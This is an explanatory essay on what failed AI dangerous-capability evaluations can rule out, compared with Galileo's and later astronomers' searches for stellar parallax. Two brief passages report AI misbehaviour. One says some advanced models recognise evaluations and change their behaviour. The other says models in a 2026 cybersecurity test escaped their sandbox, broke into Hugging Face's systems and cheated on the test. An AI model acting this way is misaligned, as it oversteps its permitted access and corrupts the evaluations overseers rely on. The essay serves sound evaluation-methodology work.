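# What a Null Result from a Dangerous-Capability Evaluation Can Rule Out, Compared with Galileo's Search for Stellar Parallax

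## What it means for a test to find nothing

A null result occurs when a test does not detect the effect or capability it was meant to detect. Null results are common in science but hard to interpret, because the effect or capability may be absent, or it may be present and the test too weak or too poorly set up to show it.

People who test artificial intelligence now face this problem. Before a company releases a new AI model, testers try to find out whether it could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and a finding of "no" may decide how many safeguards the model gets. Astronomers faced a similar problem for more than two centuries after the invention of the telescope. They were looking for a small yearly shift in the stars that should follow from the Earth's journey round the Sun, and nobody reliably measured one until the 1830s. Galileo's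 measurements of double stars were part of that search. The two cases are historically unrelated, but in both, the meaning of a null result depends on what the test would have shown had there been something to find. The astronomical case is useful for comparison because we now know that the shift exists.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. A trained biologist with a laboratory and an amateur with a laptop start with different skills and equipment, so the same model may help one of them a great deal and the other very little.

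In practice, testers turn the question into a set of tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The company picks tasks that it believes represent the skills a malicious user would need, sets a score that would signal trouble, and checks whether its model reaches that score. According to the paper, the purpose is typically to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the capability, in which case the company need not add safeguards against misuse.

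Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and some have published frameworks that set out when they will test and how the results affect a release, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The British and American governments each have a testing centre. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026, according to NIST. Cybersecurity Dive reported CAISI's plan to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release.

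The real tasks are technical and sometimes secret, so this example is a harmless invented one. Suppose a computer museum wants to know whether a model can get a chess program from 1983 running on a modern machine. The testers give the model the old source code, a command line and one hour. An attempt succeeds if the program starts and plays a legal game. They run the test 50 times, and the model fails every time.

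That null result is about the model's performance, but the museum wanted to know about its capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes the two. It adopts a definition from philosophy under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and adds that a failed performance does not imply a lack of competence.

### What the test could have shown

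The natural measure of the model's ability to get the chess program running is the share of attempts that would succeed if the museum kept testing forever. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts would almost certainly have got the program running at least once in 50, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand would most likely have failed all 50 times, as the tested model did.

A test's sensitivity to a capability of a given size is the probability that the test registers the capability if the model has it. The museum's test is very sensitive to a success rate of one in ten and hardly sensitive to one in a thousand. A measurement's detection limit is the smallest effect it would reliably show, and for this test the limit lies somewhere between those two rates. Simple arithmetic gives the limit once someone has chosen what probability of detection counts as reliable.

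Whether a capability below the limit matters depends on the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would not matter to the museum, but it might matter to a criminal who can leave it running all night and needs to get into a network only once.

A model's failures on a test are partly a matter of luck. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a capable model can fail several times in a row by chance. More trials reduce this random error, just as repeated readings do for a measuring instrument. If single readings scatter by σ, the average of *n* independent readings scatters by σ/√*n*, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the scatter to a tenth.

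Systematic error affects every trial in the same way, so running more trials does not reduce it. If the museum's test machine had no compiler for the chess program's language, and no internet connection through which the model could download one, the model would fail every trial, whether there were 50 or 5,000, whatever its abilities. In the notation above, a fixed bias *b* does not shrink as *n* grows. The extra trials may even mislead, because 5,000 failures look more convincing than 50 but show only that the model cannot do the job without a compiler.

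"The machine had a working compiler" is an auxiliary assumption, a claim other than the one under test that must be true for the result to bear on it. Any test depends on many of these. The museum also assumed that an hour was long enough, and that its scoring software would recognise a legal game of chess. It assumed that the model was making an effort, which testers could once mostly take for granted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that some of the most advanced models can now recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly. If the museum wanted to know about old software in general, it also assumed that one chess program was representative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to a related mistake, testing the parts of a system separately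 when the behaviour that matters appears only when they work together.

In AI testing, the most troublesome assumptions concern elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists some common techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a problem into steps, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. According to the institute, research has found gains comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

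*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory flaw in software. In a later project, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt, and 100% with several attempts, after testers changed its scaffolding, the software through which a model plans and uses tools. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, holds that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't describe the elicitation behind it.

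The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that developers that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what a likely misuser could manage. It is hard to say how much effort is enough, since nobody can try everything. As a compromise, METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed doing some basic elicitation and then treating the remaining failures differently according to how easily further work would fix them. By that standard, a chess attempt that failed because of a mistyped file name is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and an attempt in which the model never worked out what the code was for is better evidence.

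### Why a failure is harder to interpret than a success

Had one of the 50 attempts worked, the museum would have been close to an answer. The testers would want to reproduce the success first, in case the scoring software had slipped up or the model had come across a finished copy of the program on the disk. Such checks are not mere fussiness. In July 2026, by OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. (That showed a dangerous capability too, if not the one the testers had set out to measure.)

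Once a success holds up, however, it shows that the model can do the task, and later failures do not change that. Barnett and Thiergart describe the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The model may still do worse elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which AI systems often perform impressively in controlled tests and more poorly in real conditions. Such a gap leaves open how far the capability extends, but not whether the model has it.

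Fifty failures show much less, because one would expect them both from a model that cannot revive the program and from a capable model on a machine with no compiler. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly says that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

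A null result can be some evidence that a model lacks a capability when there is a separate reason to believe that the test would have found the capability had it been present. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of its absence "on its own". They accept that tests could in principle assess the risk of human misuse if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do, but they think current tests fall well short of that.

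This also distinguishes an informative null result from a mere absence of evidence. If nobody has ever asked the model to revive an old program, the museum has learned nothing about whether it can. The same is true if the testers asked but forgot the compiler, even though 50 recorded failures may seem like evidence. If the machine was properly equipped and skilled engineers spent weeks improving the prompts and tools, 50 failures do count against the capability, at least against a success rate above the detection limit. How heavily they count depends on how likely the test was to detect the capability if the model had it.

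The same reasoning is also an argument against alarm. If a test would have found nothing whatever the model could do, its null result doesn't change the probability that the model has a hidden capability.

### Parallax

The astronomers' test relied on parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth moves round the Sun. Similarly, if you walk a few steps to the left while watching a tree across a field, the tree seems to slide to the right against the hills behind it. The shift is larger for nearer trees, as it is for nearer stars.

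Nicolaus Copernicus's theory, which put the Sun at the centre and the Earth in orbit around it, predicts such a shift. In six months the Earth moves to the opposite side of its orbit, about 300 million kilometres away. A near star should therefore appear to move slightly against more distant ones and return to its place after a year. If the Earth stands still, the observer never changes position and there is no reason to expect parallax. The rival theories therefore disagreed about something that a good enough instrument could check.

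The precision needed to detect parallax depended on how far away the stars were. For angles this small, the parallax in radians is roughly *a*/*d*, where *a* is the distance from the Earth to the Sun and *d* is the distance to the star, so doubling the distance halves the parallax. The Earth's motion does not determine *d*, so the theory predicted a shift but not that it would be large enough to see.

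Stellar parallax turned out to be tiny. The European Space Agency's *A history of astrometry* credits the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel with the first reliable published measurement, in 1838, of 0.314 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and Bessel's figure is about the angle that a two-centimetre coin covers at a distance of 13 kilometres. John Flamsteed's star catalogue of 1725 gave positions to within 10 to 20 arcseconds. Even if the errors were only 10 arcseconds and purely random, an astronomer would have needed to average about a thousand observations to reduce the error to the size of Bessel's shift. James Bradley discovered in the 1720s that the Earth's motion also shifts the apparent positions of stars slightly towards the direction in which the Earth is travelling, an effect called aberration. This effect is separate from parallax, and averaging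 repeated observations does not remove it.

Until astronomers detected parallax, what they could conclude from its absence depended on what they already assumed. Those who assumed that the stars were fairly close had grounds to conclude that the Earth does not move, while those who already accepted that the Earth moves could conclude that the stars are immensely far away. According to ESA, the failure to find parallax supported Isaac Newton's belief in enormous stellar distances in this second way. Galileo, who measured pairs of stars with an early telescope, also had to assume something about their distances.

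Two questions therefore apply to Galileo's measurements and to each kind of evidence about AI models: what is the smallest thing the test would have detected, and what had to be true for the test to detect it?

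## What Galileo's double-star measurements could rule out

Galileo thought that the stars were suns at very different distances from the Earth. If so, some faint and distant stars should lie almost directly behind bright, nearer ones, and a telescope should show the two side by side. As the Earth goes round the Sun, the near star should shift more than the far one, so their apparent separation should change over the year. This yearly change is called differential parallax. It is easier to look for than the parallax of a single star, because the astronomer needs to know only how far apart the two stars appear, not the exact position of either.

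Lodovico Ramponi described the method to Galileo in a letter of 1611 and encouraged him to try it, according to *Galileo's Double Star*, by the physics teacher and historian Christopher Graney. In 1610 Galileo had announced that Venus shows phases like the Moon's, which meant that Venus circles the Sun. That ruled out Ptolemy's ancient system but did not show that the Earth moves. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a system that predicts the same phases, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Tycho's system predicts no stellar parallax, though, so Galileo had good reason to look for parallax, which could decide between Tycho's system and Copernicus's.

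### The observations of 1617

Mizar, the middle star in the handle of the Big Dipper, looks like one star to the naked eye and two through a small telescope. On 7 January 1617 Galileo's former student Benedetto Castelli wrote to him recommending it, saying that "in our pursuit" one could not wish for better. Leos Ondra (1999), in *A New View Of Mizar*, traced this letter and the note that Galileo made soon afterwards, which is now in the National Library in Florence. The note is undated, but it gives the Earth's position in its orbit, which corresponds to 15 January, and the year is probably 1617 because Castelli had just written about the star.

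Galileo recorded the brighter star as a disc with a radius of 3 arcseconds and the fainter one with a radius of 2, with a gap of 10 arcseconds between their edges, which puts their centres 15 arcseconds apart. The European satellite Hipparcos measured the separation as 14.43 arcseconds in the 1990s.

He then calculated the distance to the brighter star. The Sun appears about 1,800 arcseconds wide, or 300 times as wide as the star's disc. An object looks 300 times smaller when it is 300 times farther away, so he concluded that the star was 300 times as far from us as the Sun. In his note, he stated the assumption behind this distance, which Ondra's article translates as "if the star is posited to be as big as the Sun".

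On 4 February he sketched a group of stars in Orion that includes three members of the Trapezium, a tight cluster of young stars. He noted that their discs varied in width by a factor of four or five, but he did not measure them.

### How small a change he could have seen

Graney and Sipes (2009), in *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations*, conclude that Galileo could measure positions and sizes to about 2 arcseconds. Several of his observations support this figure. Graney (2008), in *Objects in Telescope Are Farther Than They Appear*, reports that Galileo measured Jupiter's apparent width as 41.5 arcseconds and found a few months later that it had shrunk to 39.25 as the planet moved away. Galileo also recorded the distances between Jupiter and its moons to within a tenth of Jupiter's radius, or about 2 arcseconds. His sketch of the Trapezium closely matches the modern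 positions of stars less than 15 arcseconds apart.

The historian Harald Siebert, who published a study of Galileo's search for parallax in 2005, thought the close match between Galileo's 15 arcseconds for Mizar and the modern value was an accident, as Graney reports in *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax*. He may be right, since an observer whose typical error was 5 arcseconds would still come within 0.6 arcseconds of the true value about one time in ten. The observations of Jupiter and the Trapezium are harder to explain as accidents, so they are the better reason to trust the figure of 2 arcseconds. But a parallax search requires measuring the same pair of stars several months apart, which these observations don't quite do.

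Fortunately, not much hangs on this disagreement, because the shift that Galileo should have expected was enormous.

### The shift he should have expected

Astronomers call the average distance from the Earth to the Sun an astronomical unit, or AU. There are about 206,265 arcseconds in a radian, so the earlier formula for parallax, *a*/*d*, gives a star at a distance of *d* AU a parallax of

*p* ≈ 206,265 / *d* arcseconds.

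By this convention, the parallax *p* is the angle that the radius of the Earth's orbit would span as seen from the star. The Earth crosses the full width of its orbit in six months, so the star's apparent position can shift by as much as twice *p*. Early astronomers sometimes gave this full shift as the parallax, which matters when comparing their figures.

At 300 AU, Mizar's brighter star has a parallax of 688 arcseconds. Galileo's note gives no distance for the fainter star, but Graney and Sipes apply his method to it. Its disc is two-thirds as wide, so if it is also as big as the Sun it must be one and a half times as far away, at 450 AU, with a parallax of 458 arcseconds. The difference is

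688 − 458 = 230 arcseconds.

That is more than a hundred times the 2 arcseconds that Galileo could measure. It is also fifteen times the separation of the two stars, so they should have visibly swung around each other within a few months. Even if Siebert is right about the accident, and Galileo could only have noticed a change as big as the separation, he could hardly have missed this one.

The calculation also works in the other direction, starting from the assumption that the Earth moves. If the fainter star is one and a half times as far away as the nearer one, the difference between their parallaxes is a third of the nearer star's parallax. If Galileo watched through the year and saw no change greater than 2 arcseconds, the nearer star's parallax can be at most 6 arcseconds, which puts it at least about 34,000 AU away. Its disc is 6 arcseconds wide, so at that distance the star would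 have to be about 115 times as wide as the Sun.

More generally, if the farther star is *k* times as far away as the nearer one, and the smallest change the observer would notice is Δ, then the nearer star's distance must be at least

*d* = 206,265 × (1 − 1/*k*) / Δ.

The table gives some results. The last column assumes, as Galileo did, that the disc is the body of the star.

| Distance ratio, *k* | Smallest noticeable change, Δ | The nearer star lies beyond | Its width is at least |
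|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 arcseconds | 34,000 AU | 115 Suns |
| 1.5 | 15 arcseconds | 4,600 AU | 15 Suns |
| 1.1 | 2 arcseconds | 9,400 AU | 31 Suns |
| 1.01 | 2 arcseconds | 1,000 AU | 3.4 Suns |
| 1 | any | no limit | no limit |

Three of the rows have the same detection limit of 2 arcseconds, but their distances range from 1,000 to 34,000 AU. The limit that the null result puts on distance depends heavily on *k*, which Galileo could not measure and could only infer from the discs. If the two stars are at the same distance, they shift together, so an unchanged separation puts no limit on how near they are.

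### Whether he looked

Graney thinks Galileo probably went back to Mizar to look for a change, but knows of no record that he did. The null result is therefore a reconstruction of a second observation that may not have happened. We can be confident of what Galileo would have seen, because the two stars have hardly moved relative to each other since. Ondra gives a separation of 13.88 arcseconds from James Bradley's eighteenth-century measurement, about half an arcsecond less than the Hipparcos figure.

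Some indirect evidence suggests that Galileo was searching for parallax. Ramponi had told him about the method, and Castelli's phrase about a shared pursuit suggests a common project. Castelli also reported another double star at the end of January 1617 and one in Scorpius ten years later. But Castelli's letters never state the purpose, and Galileo's replies are lost. Ondra suggests that the two may have preferred to discuss it in person, since the Church had declared in 1616 that nobody could hold or defend the Copernican doctrine. Graney argues that Galileo's figures would have led him to expect an easy detection, so it would be strange if he had never checked. This is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what a person would probably have done.

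The missing record matters because the value of a search depends on details such as when the observations were made. Even with a perfect telescope, two observations exactly a year apart would show no parallax, however near the stars were, because the Earth would be back at the same point in its orbit.

There was at least one apparent detection, in November 1616, when Castelli told Galileo about a faint star near Mizar and insisted that it had moved slightly since the previous summer. An eighteenth-century professor also thought he saw the star move. He announced it as a new planet and named it after his ruler, the Landgrave Ludwig, so it became known as Sidus Ludoviciana, or Ludwig's star. Ondra describes it as an ordinary background star. Neither reported movement was real, which shows that a test near the limit of an instrument can also produce false positives.

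Galileo finally published the idea in 1632, in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*. His spokesman, Salviati, says that some stars may be two or three times as far away as others. He suggests that if an observer with a telescope found a tiny star very close to a large one, "some sensible alterations" might take place between them. He does not mention Mizar or any other pair that Galileo and Castelli had found. Graney remarks that the passage reads as though Galileo had never observed Mizar.

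Other numbers in the *Dialogue* make this even odder. The *Dialogue* gives a star of the first magnitude, the brightest class, an apparent width of 5 arcseconds, and a star of the sixth magnitude, the faintest the naked eye can see, a width of 5/6 of an arcsecond. By Galileo's method, these stars lie at 360 and 2,160 AU. A pair with one star of each magnitude would have a differential parallax of nearly 480 arcseconds, about a quarter of the full Moon's width. Anyone who believed those distances should have expected the proposed test to succeed on the first suitable pair. It is still unclear why Galileo presented the test as a hope for the future.

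### Did the null result count against Copernicus?

Siebert describes the Copernicans' position as "win-win". Finding parallax would be powerful evidence that the Earth moves, and if they found none, they could answer, as Copernicus himself had, that the stars were too far away for parallax to be detected.

Graney argues that it could hurt them, because Galileo had measured the stars' discs, and by the understanding of the time those discs determined the stars' distances. Galileo therefore could not choose the distances freely. In *Galileo's Double Star*, Graney goes as far as to say that the data were evidence that the Earth did not move. In his paper on Galileo's accuracy, he claims more cautiously that either the Earth was at rest or the stars were not suns at differing distances.

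Tycho had raised a version of this difficulty before the telescope existed. To the naked eye, a star of medium brightness looks about an arcminute wide. If parallax was too small for Tycho's instruments to detect, then the Earth's orbit, seen from such a star, could look no more than about an arcminute wide. Because the distance is the same in both directions, the star would have to be at least about as wide as the orbit. Tycho thought it absurd that stars should be so much bigger than the Sun.

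Galileo's telescope seemed to help with this, because it showed discs only a few arcseconds wide. But it could also have revealed much smaller shifts, and the argument depends only on the ratio of the two:

true width in AU = apparent width / parallax.

If Mizar's disc is 6 arcseconds wide and its parallax is at most 6 arcseconds, the star must be at least one AU wide, or half the width of the Earth's orbit. The telescope had reduced both the disc size and the parallax limit about tenfold, so the Copernicans still needed giant stars about as large as before. They could still explain the missing parallax by saying that the stars were very distant, but then they had to give up the idea that the stars were like the Sun.

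Graney and Sipes consider another way to explain the missing parallax, which is to let roughly Sun-like stars differ in size. If Mizar's brighter star is as big as the Sun and lies at 300 AU, the fainter one could be two-thirds as big and at nearly the same distance. The two would have to be within 0.875 AU of each other along the line of sight to keep the change in their separation below 2 arcseconds. This is close to the truth, at least in treating Mizar as a real pair. But the Trapezium would then need stars that differ in size by a factor of four or five, which Graney and Sipes call a fatal break with Galileo's system. If stars vary that much, a small disc may belong to a small star instead of a distant one, so the size of a disc is no longer a guide to distance.

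The null result certainly ruled out Galileo's way of measuring distances. It did not rule out the Earth's motion, so "proved" is too strong. The prediction of 230 arcseconds assumed that the Earth moved, the discs were real, the stars were equal in size, and the pair was a chance alignment. The absence of a shift showed that at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which, an example of Duhem's thesis. Followers of Tycho could reasonably reject the Earth's motion, while Copernicans could reject one of the others. The null result still made the Copernican position less attractive, which the win-win description leaves out. How much less attractive depended on how plausible one found giant or paired stars before looking through the telescope.

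Galileo saw the stars as discs, took these for solid bodies, and used them to argue for Copernicus. The German astronomer Simon Marius did too, except that he concluded in 1614 that the discs supported Tycho, according to *On the telescopic disks of stars* (Graney and Grayson, 2010).

### The discs were not the stars

When light from a point passes through a round opening, it spreads out, an effect called diffraction. A telescope therefore shows a star as a small bright disc surrounded by faint rings, even if the star is far too distant for its true width to be visible. The radius of the disc, out to the first dark ring, is

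θ = 1.22 λ / *D*,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and *D* is the width of the telescope's opening. Graney and Sipes find that an opening of 34 millimetres best reproduces Galileo's figures for Mizar, and for green light this gives a radius of about 4 arcseconds. The formula doesn't contain the size of the star or its distance.

Every star produces a disc with the same radius, but Galileo saw different sizes because the disc fades towards its edge and the eye sees only the part that is bright enough to register. More of the disc is visible for a bright star than for a faint one. Graney calculates that, across the middle range of brightness, the visible width falls almost in a straight line as the stars get fainter. This is what Galileo would have expected if the stars were identical suns and the faint ones were farther away.

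Repeating the measurements would not have exposed the mistake, because the discs were reproducible and other observers with good small telescopes saw them too. Graney and Sipes checked this by building a mathematical model of Galileo's telescope and eye and applying it to seven bright double stars, including Mizar. Galileo's method puts the brighter stars in these pairs between 290 and 462 AU away, so the other pairs would have led him to much the same contradiction. Sipes also observed most of the pairs through a modern telescope with its opening masked down to 35 millimetres, and thought the stars looked as clearly like discs as a planet does.

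Galileo tested his assumption by watching Sirius from darkness until sunrise. To the naked eye, the star shrank and vanished as the sky brightened, but through the telescope it looked the same. He concluded that the telescope removes a false glare and shows the true body of the star. The observation was sound and showed that the telescope removed one source of error, but it could not rule out that the telescope had introduced another.

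Better checks came later. In 1659 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens reported that stars shrink to points when seen through smoked glass, which a solid disc would not do. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, replied that the soot merely let thin rays through and so made the stars look smaller. In 1720 Edmond Halley described a much stronger test, which did not depend on how a telescope forms an image. If a bright star were really four arcseconds wide, the Moon's edge would take several seconds to cover it, and the star would fade gradually. Instead, it vanishes at once. In 1835 George Airy completed the explanation by working out the diffraction pattern and showing why brighter stars have wider discs.

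Ondra gives Mizar's distance as 78 light years, which is nearly 5 million AU, or about 16,000 times what Galileo calculated. Its parallax is about 0.04 arcseconds. The brighter star is itself a close pair that no ordinary telescope can separate. Each star in that pair is expected to appear about 0.0008 arcseconds wide, so Galileo's 6-arcsecond disc was thousands of times too wide.

### The two stars belong together

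Mizar was also a poor test of the Earth's motion because its two visible stars orbit each other and are at practically the same distance from us. Ondra writes that the attempt was therefore bound to fail.

At Mizar's distance, a separation of 14.43 arcseconds corresponds to about 345 AU across the line of sight. If the fainter star were also 345 AU behind the brighter one, their parallaxes would differ by about three millionths of an arcsecond. Galileo's detection limit was nearly 700,000 times larger.

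Using too weak an instrument is a different failure from choosing the wrong stars, as Castelli's faint star shows. Sidus Ludoviciana appears in the same telescopic view as Mizar, but by Ondra's estimate it is roughly five times as far away as Mizar's neighbour Alcor, which is at 81 light years. The method needs a background star like this. The differential parallax between it and Mizar would be about 0.03 arcseconds, roughly 60 times too small for Galileo to see. A good enough instrument would reveal it, but would still show almost no differential parallax between Mizar's two bright components, because they are the wrong pair of stars for the method.

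A larger telescope would also have reduced the error in the distances, because a wider opening makes the diffraction discs smaller, and smaller discs would have made the stars seem farther away. But it would not have made Mizar a suitable pair, just as extra trials would not have given the computer museum's machine a compiler.

Graney and Sipes mention newer research by Siebert, according to which several astronomers in the first half of the seventeenth century already thought of double stars as systems. Historians usually date the idea much later. Galileo could therefore have considered that some double stars were real pairs, even if he had no means of confirming it.

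### From silence to stated limits

Galileo never stated the largest parallax his measurements could have missed, but James Bradley later did so for his own. In the 1720s, Bradley was looking for parallax in stars that passed almost directly overhead when he instead found the aberration of light, a yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions caused by the Earth's speed. After correcting for aberration, he could estimate how large a parallax the remaining errors might hide. He had made more than 70 observations of Gamma Draconis in a year, and only one, which he had marked as doubtful because of cloud, differed from his prediction by more than 2 arcseconds.

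Bradley's report was a letter to Halley, which the Royal Society heard in January 1729, according to the University of St Andrews. He wrote that the parallax of Gamma Draconis and of a second star was less than 2 arcseconds, and that he believed he would have noticed it if it were 1. He concluded that Gamma Draconis was more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun. That figure shows that he was counting the full swing across the Earth's orbit, so his limit of 1 arcsecond is half an arcsecond in the modern convention.

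Bradley's null result also meant something different from Galileo's. Aberration was evidence that the Earth moves, and it did not depend on the stars' distance. With the Earth's motion established separately, the absence of parallax no longer had to count against that motion, and astronomers could treat the null result as a measurement of distance. Bradley acknowledged that a determined opponent could still object, but he did not expect many to.

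Half a century later the astronomer William Herschel, in *On the Parallax of the Fixed Stars* (1782), examined how far Bradley's limit extended. Herschel doubted that the instrument could reliably show even 2 arcseconds in a single observation, but he accepted that figure because Bradley had observed so often and so carefully. He did not accept that the limit applied to all stars, as other authors had assumed. Gamma Draconis, the star Bradley had measured, is not one of the brightest, and Herschel thought that brighter stars were probably nearer. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, stars of the first magnitude might still have a parallax of several seconds.

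Herschel was harsher about 45 observations of Sirius that the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande had cited as evidence against parallax. Some differed from the average by 3 or 4 arcseconds, so two observations could differ from each other by 6 or 8. Herschel judged that they gave no evidence for or against a parallax, since changes in how much the air bent starlight could hide it.

Herschel planned to return to double stars, and he credited Galileo with the idea. He wanted pairs no more than about 5 arcseconds apart, because almost everything that disturbs the position of one star then disturbs the other by the same amount. He calculated that an ordinary change in temperature and air pressure would alter the apparent separation of such a pair by less than a thousandth of an arcsecond, even low in the sky. This improved on Galileo's proposal, in which Galileo had not discussed removing such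 errors. But Herschel kept Galileo's assumption that the fainter star was the more distant one. He therefore looked for pairs of very unequal brightness and dismissed Castor, a double star in Gemini, because its two stars were too similar in brightness to be useful.

In 1779 the line joining Castor's two stars made an angle of 32°47′ with a reference direction in the sky. By 1803 the angle was 10°53′, yet the distance between the stars had not perceptibly changed. Parallax could not explain this, since it would return the stars to their starting positions every year. In his *Account of the Changes That Have Happened* (1803), Herschel considered other explanations. The small star might be drifting past a more distant or a nearer one, Castor might be moving, or the Sun might be carrying the observer along. He found, for example, that Castor's known motion across the sky should have brought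 the two discs almost into contact, but it had not. He concluded that many double stars, including Castor, were "real binary combinations", held together by mutual attraction.

Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, noted that Herschel began his search assuming that the pairs were unconnected. Herschel overturned that assumption after twenty-five years of careful measurement. He could do so only because he had recorded the angles and dates as well as whether he had found parallax.

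His son John Herschel, in *On the Parallax of the Fixed Stars* (1826), saw no reason to assume that bright stars are near and faint ones far, and thought that many faint stars might be nearer than the brightest. He also proposed watching for a yearly change in the angle of a pair, which astronomers could measure more finely than the separation. For two stars 3 arcseconds apart, he reckoned that persistent observers would eventually detect a regular change of half a degree, which corresponds to a difference in parallax of about a fortieth of an arcsecond. He listed dozens of suitable pairs, with the best dates to observe each one and the parallax that a half-degree change would indicate. An astronomer who used the list would know beforehand what parallax a null result would rule out, provided that the two stars were not at the same distance.

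Friedrich Bessel published a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds for 61 Cygni in 1838. This corresponds to a full swing of about 0.63 arcseconds, which is below the limit Bradley had given for other stars a century earlier. In 1832 and 1833, Thomas Henderson had collected observations from which he could have found the parallax of Alpha Centauri, but he did not work it out until 1839, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's *The Distances of the Stars* (2020) reports that Mark Reid and Karl Menten could generally reproduce the results of Bessel, Henderson and their contemporary Wilhelm Struve from the original publications, though some of the early values had been statistically inconsistent.

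Bessel's star was a bound pair, like Mizar. He looked for parallax in the pair's position against two fainter stars nearby in the sky, not in the separation between its two members. Galileo's method worked because the fainter stars really were much farther away.

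## How large a capability can hide behind zero successes

James Bradley could estimate the largest parallax his observations might have missed. Testers of AI models can likewise estimate the highest success rate that a run of failures might have hidden by chance, and they need little more than the number of trials to do it. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so that one outcome does not affect the next, and that the model has the same chance of success every time.

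### The rule of three

Suppose that the computer museum's model has a probability *p* of getting the chess program running on any one attempt. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − *p*, so it fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a high success rate would rarely produce such a run. To find the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which *n* straight failures would be a one-in-twenty fluke. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

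*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 50 failures, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 5.8%. The bound is about 3/*n*, which can be worked out without a calculator. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3. For the museum, it gives 6%.

Doctors know the shortcut as the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a colleague, and recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4%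 to 12%, depending on the series.

A model with a true success rate above 5.8% would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 50 attempts. The 5.8% is a bound, not an estimate of the model's success rate. Nor is there necessarily a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail all 50 attempts with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so it would usually produce the museum's result.

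Both the 95% confidence level and the way of applying it are conventions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the interval that splits the permitted error between a lower and an upper limit. At 95% confidence, that version would put the museum's upper limit at 7.1% from the same 50 failures.

Before they start, testers can also run the calculation backwards to find out how many trials they need. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. To show with 90% confidence that an additional treatment brings the rate below 31%, researchers need only seven patients, provided that none of them loses any hearing. Ruling out rarer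 events takes far more trials. To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, the museum would need 299 trials without a success, and to rule out 0.1% it would need 2,995.

For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, so it cannot make up for poor detection.

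### When an attacker can try again

An attacker who needs to succeed only once can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% in 300.

If the true rate were at the museum's upper bound, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker's chance of any success is below 5%, the testers need about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 100 attempts, they need nearly 6,000 failed trials.

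Retrying helps most when failure has little consequence and success is obvious, as in trying to break into a computer network. It helps much less when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory with a recipe that may be wrong.

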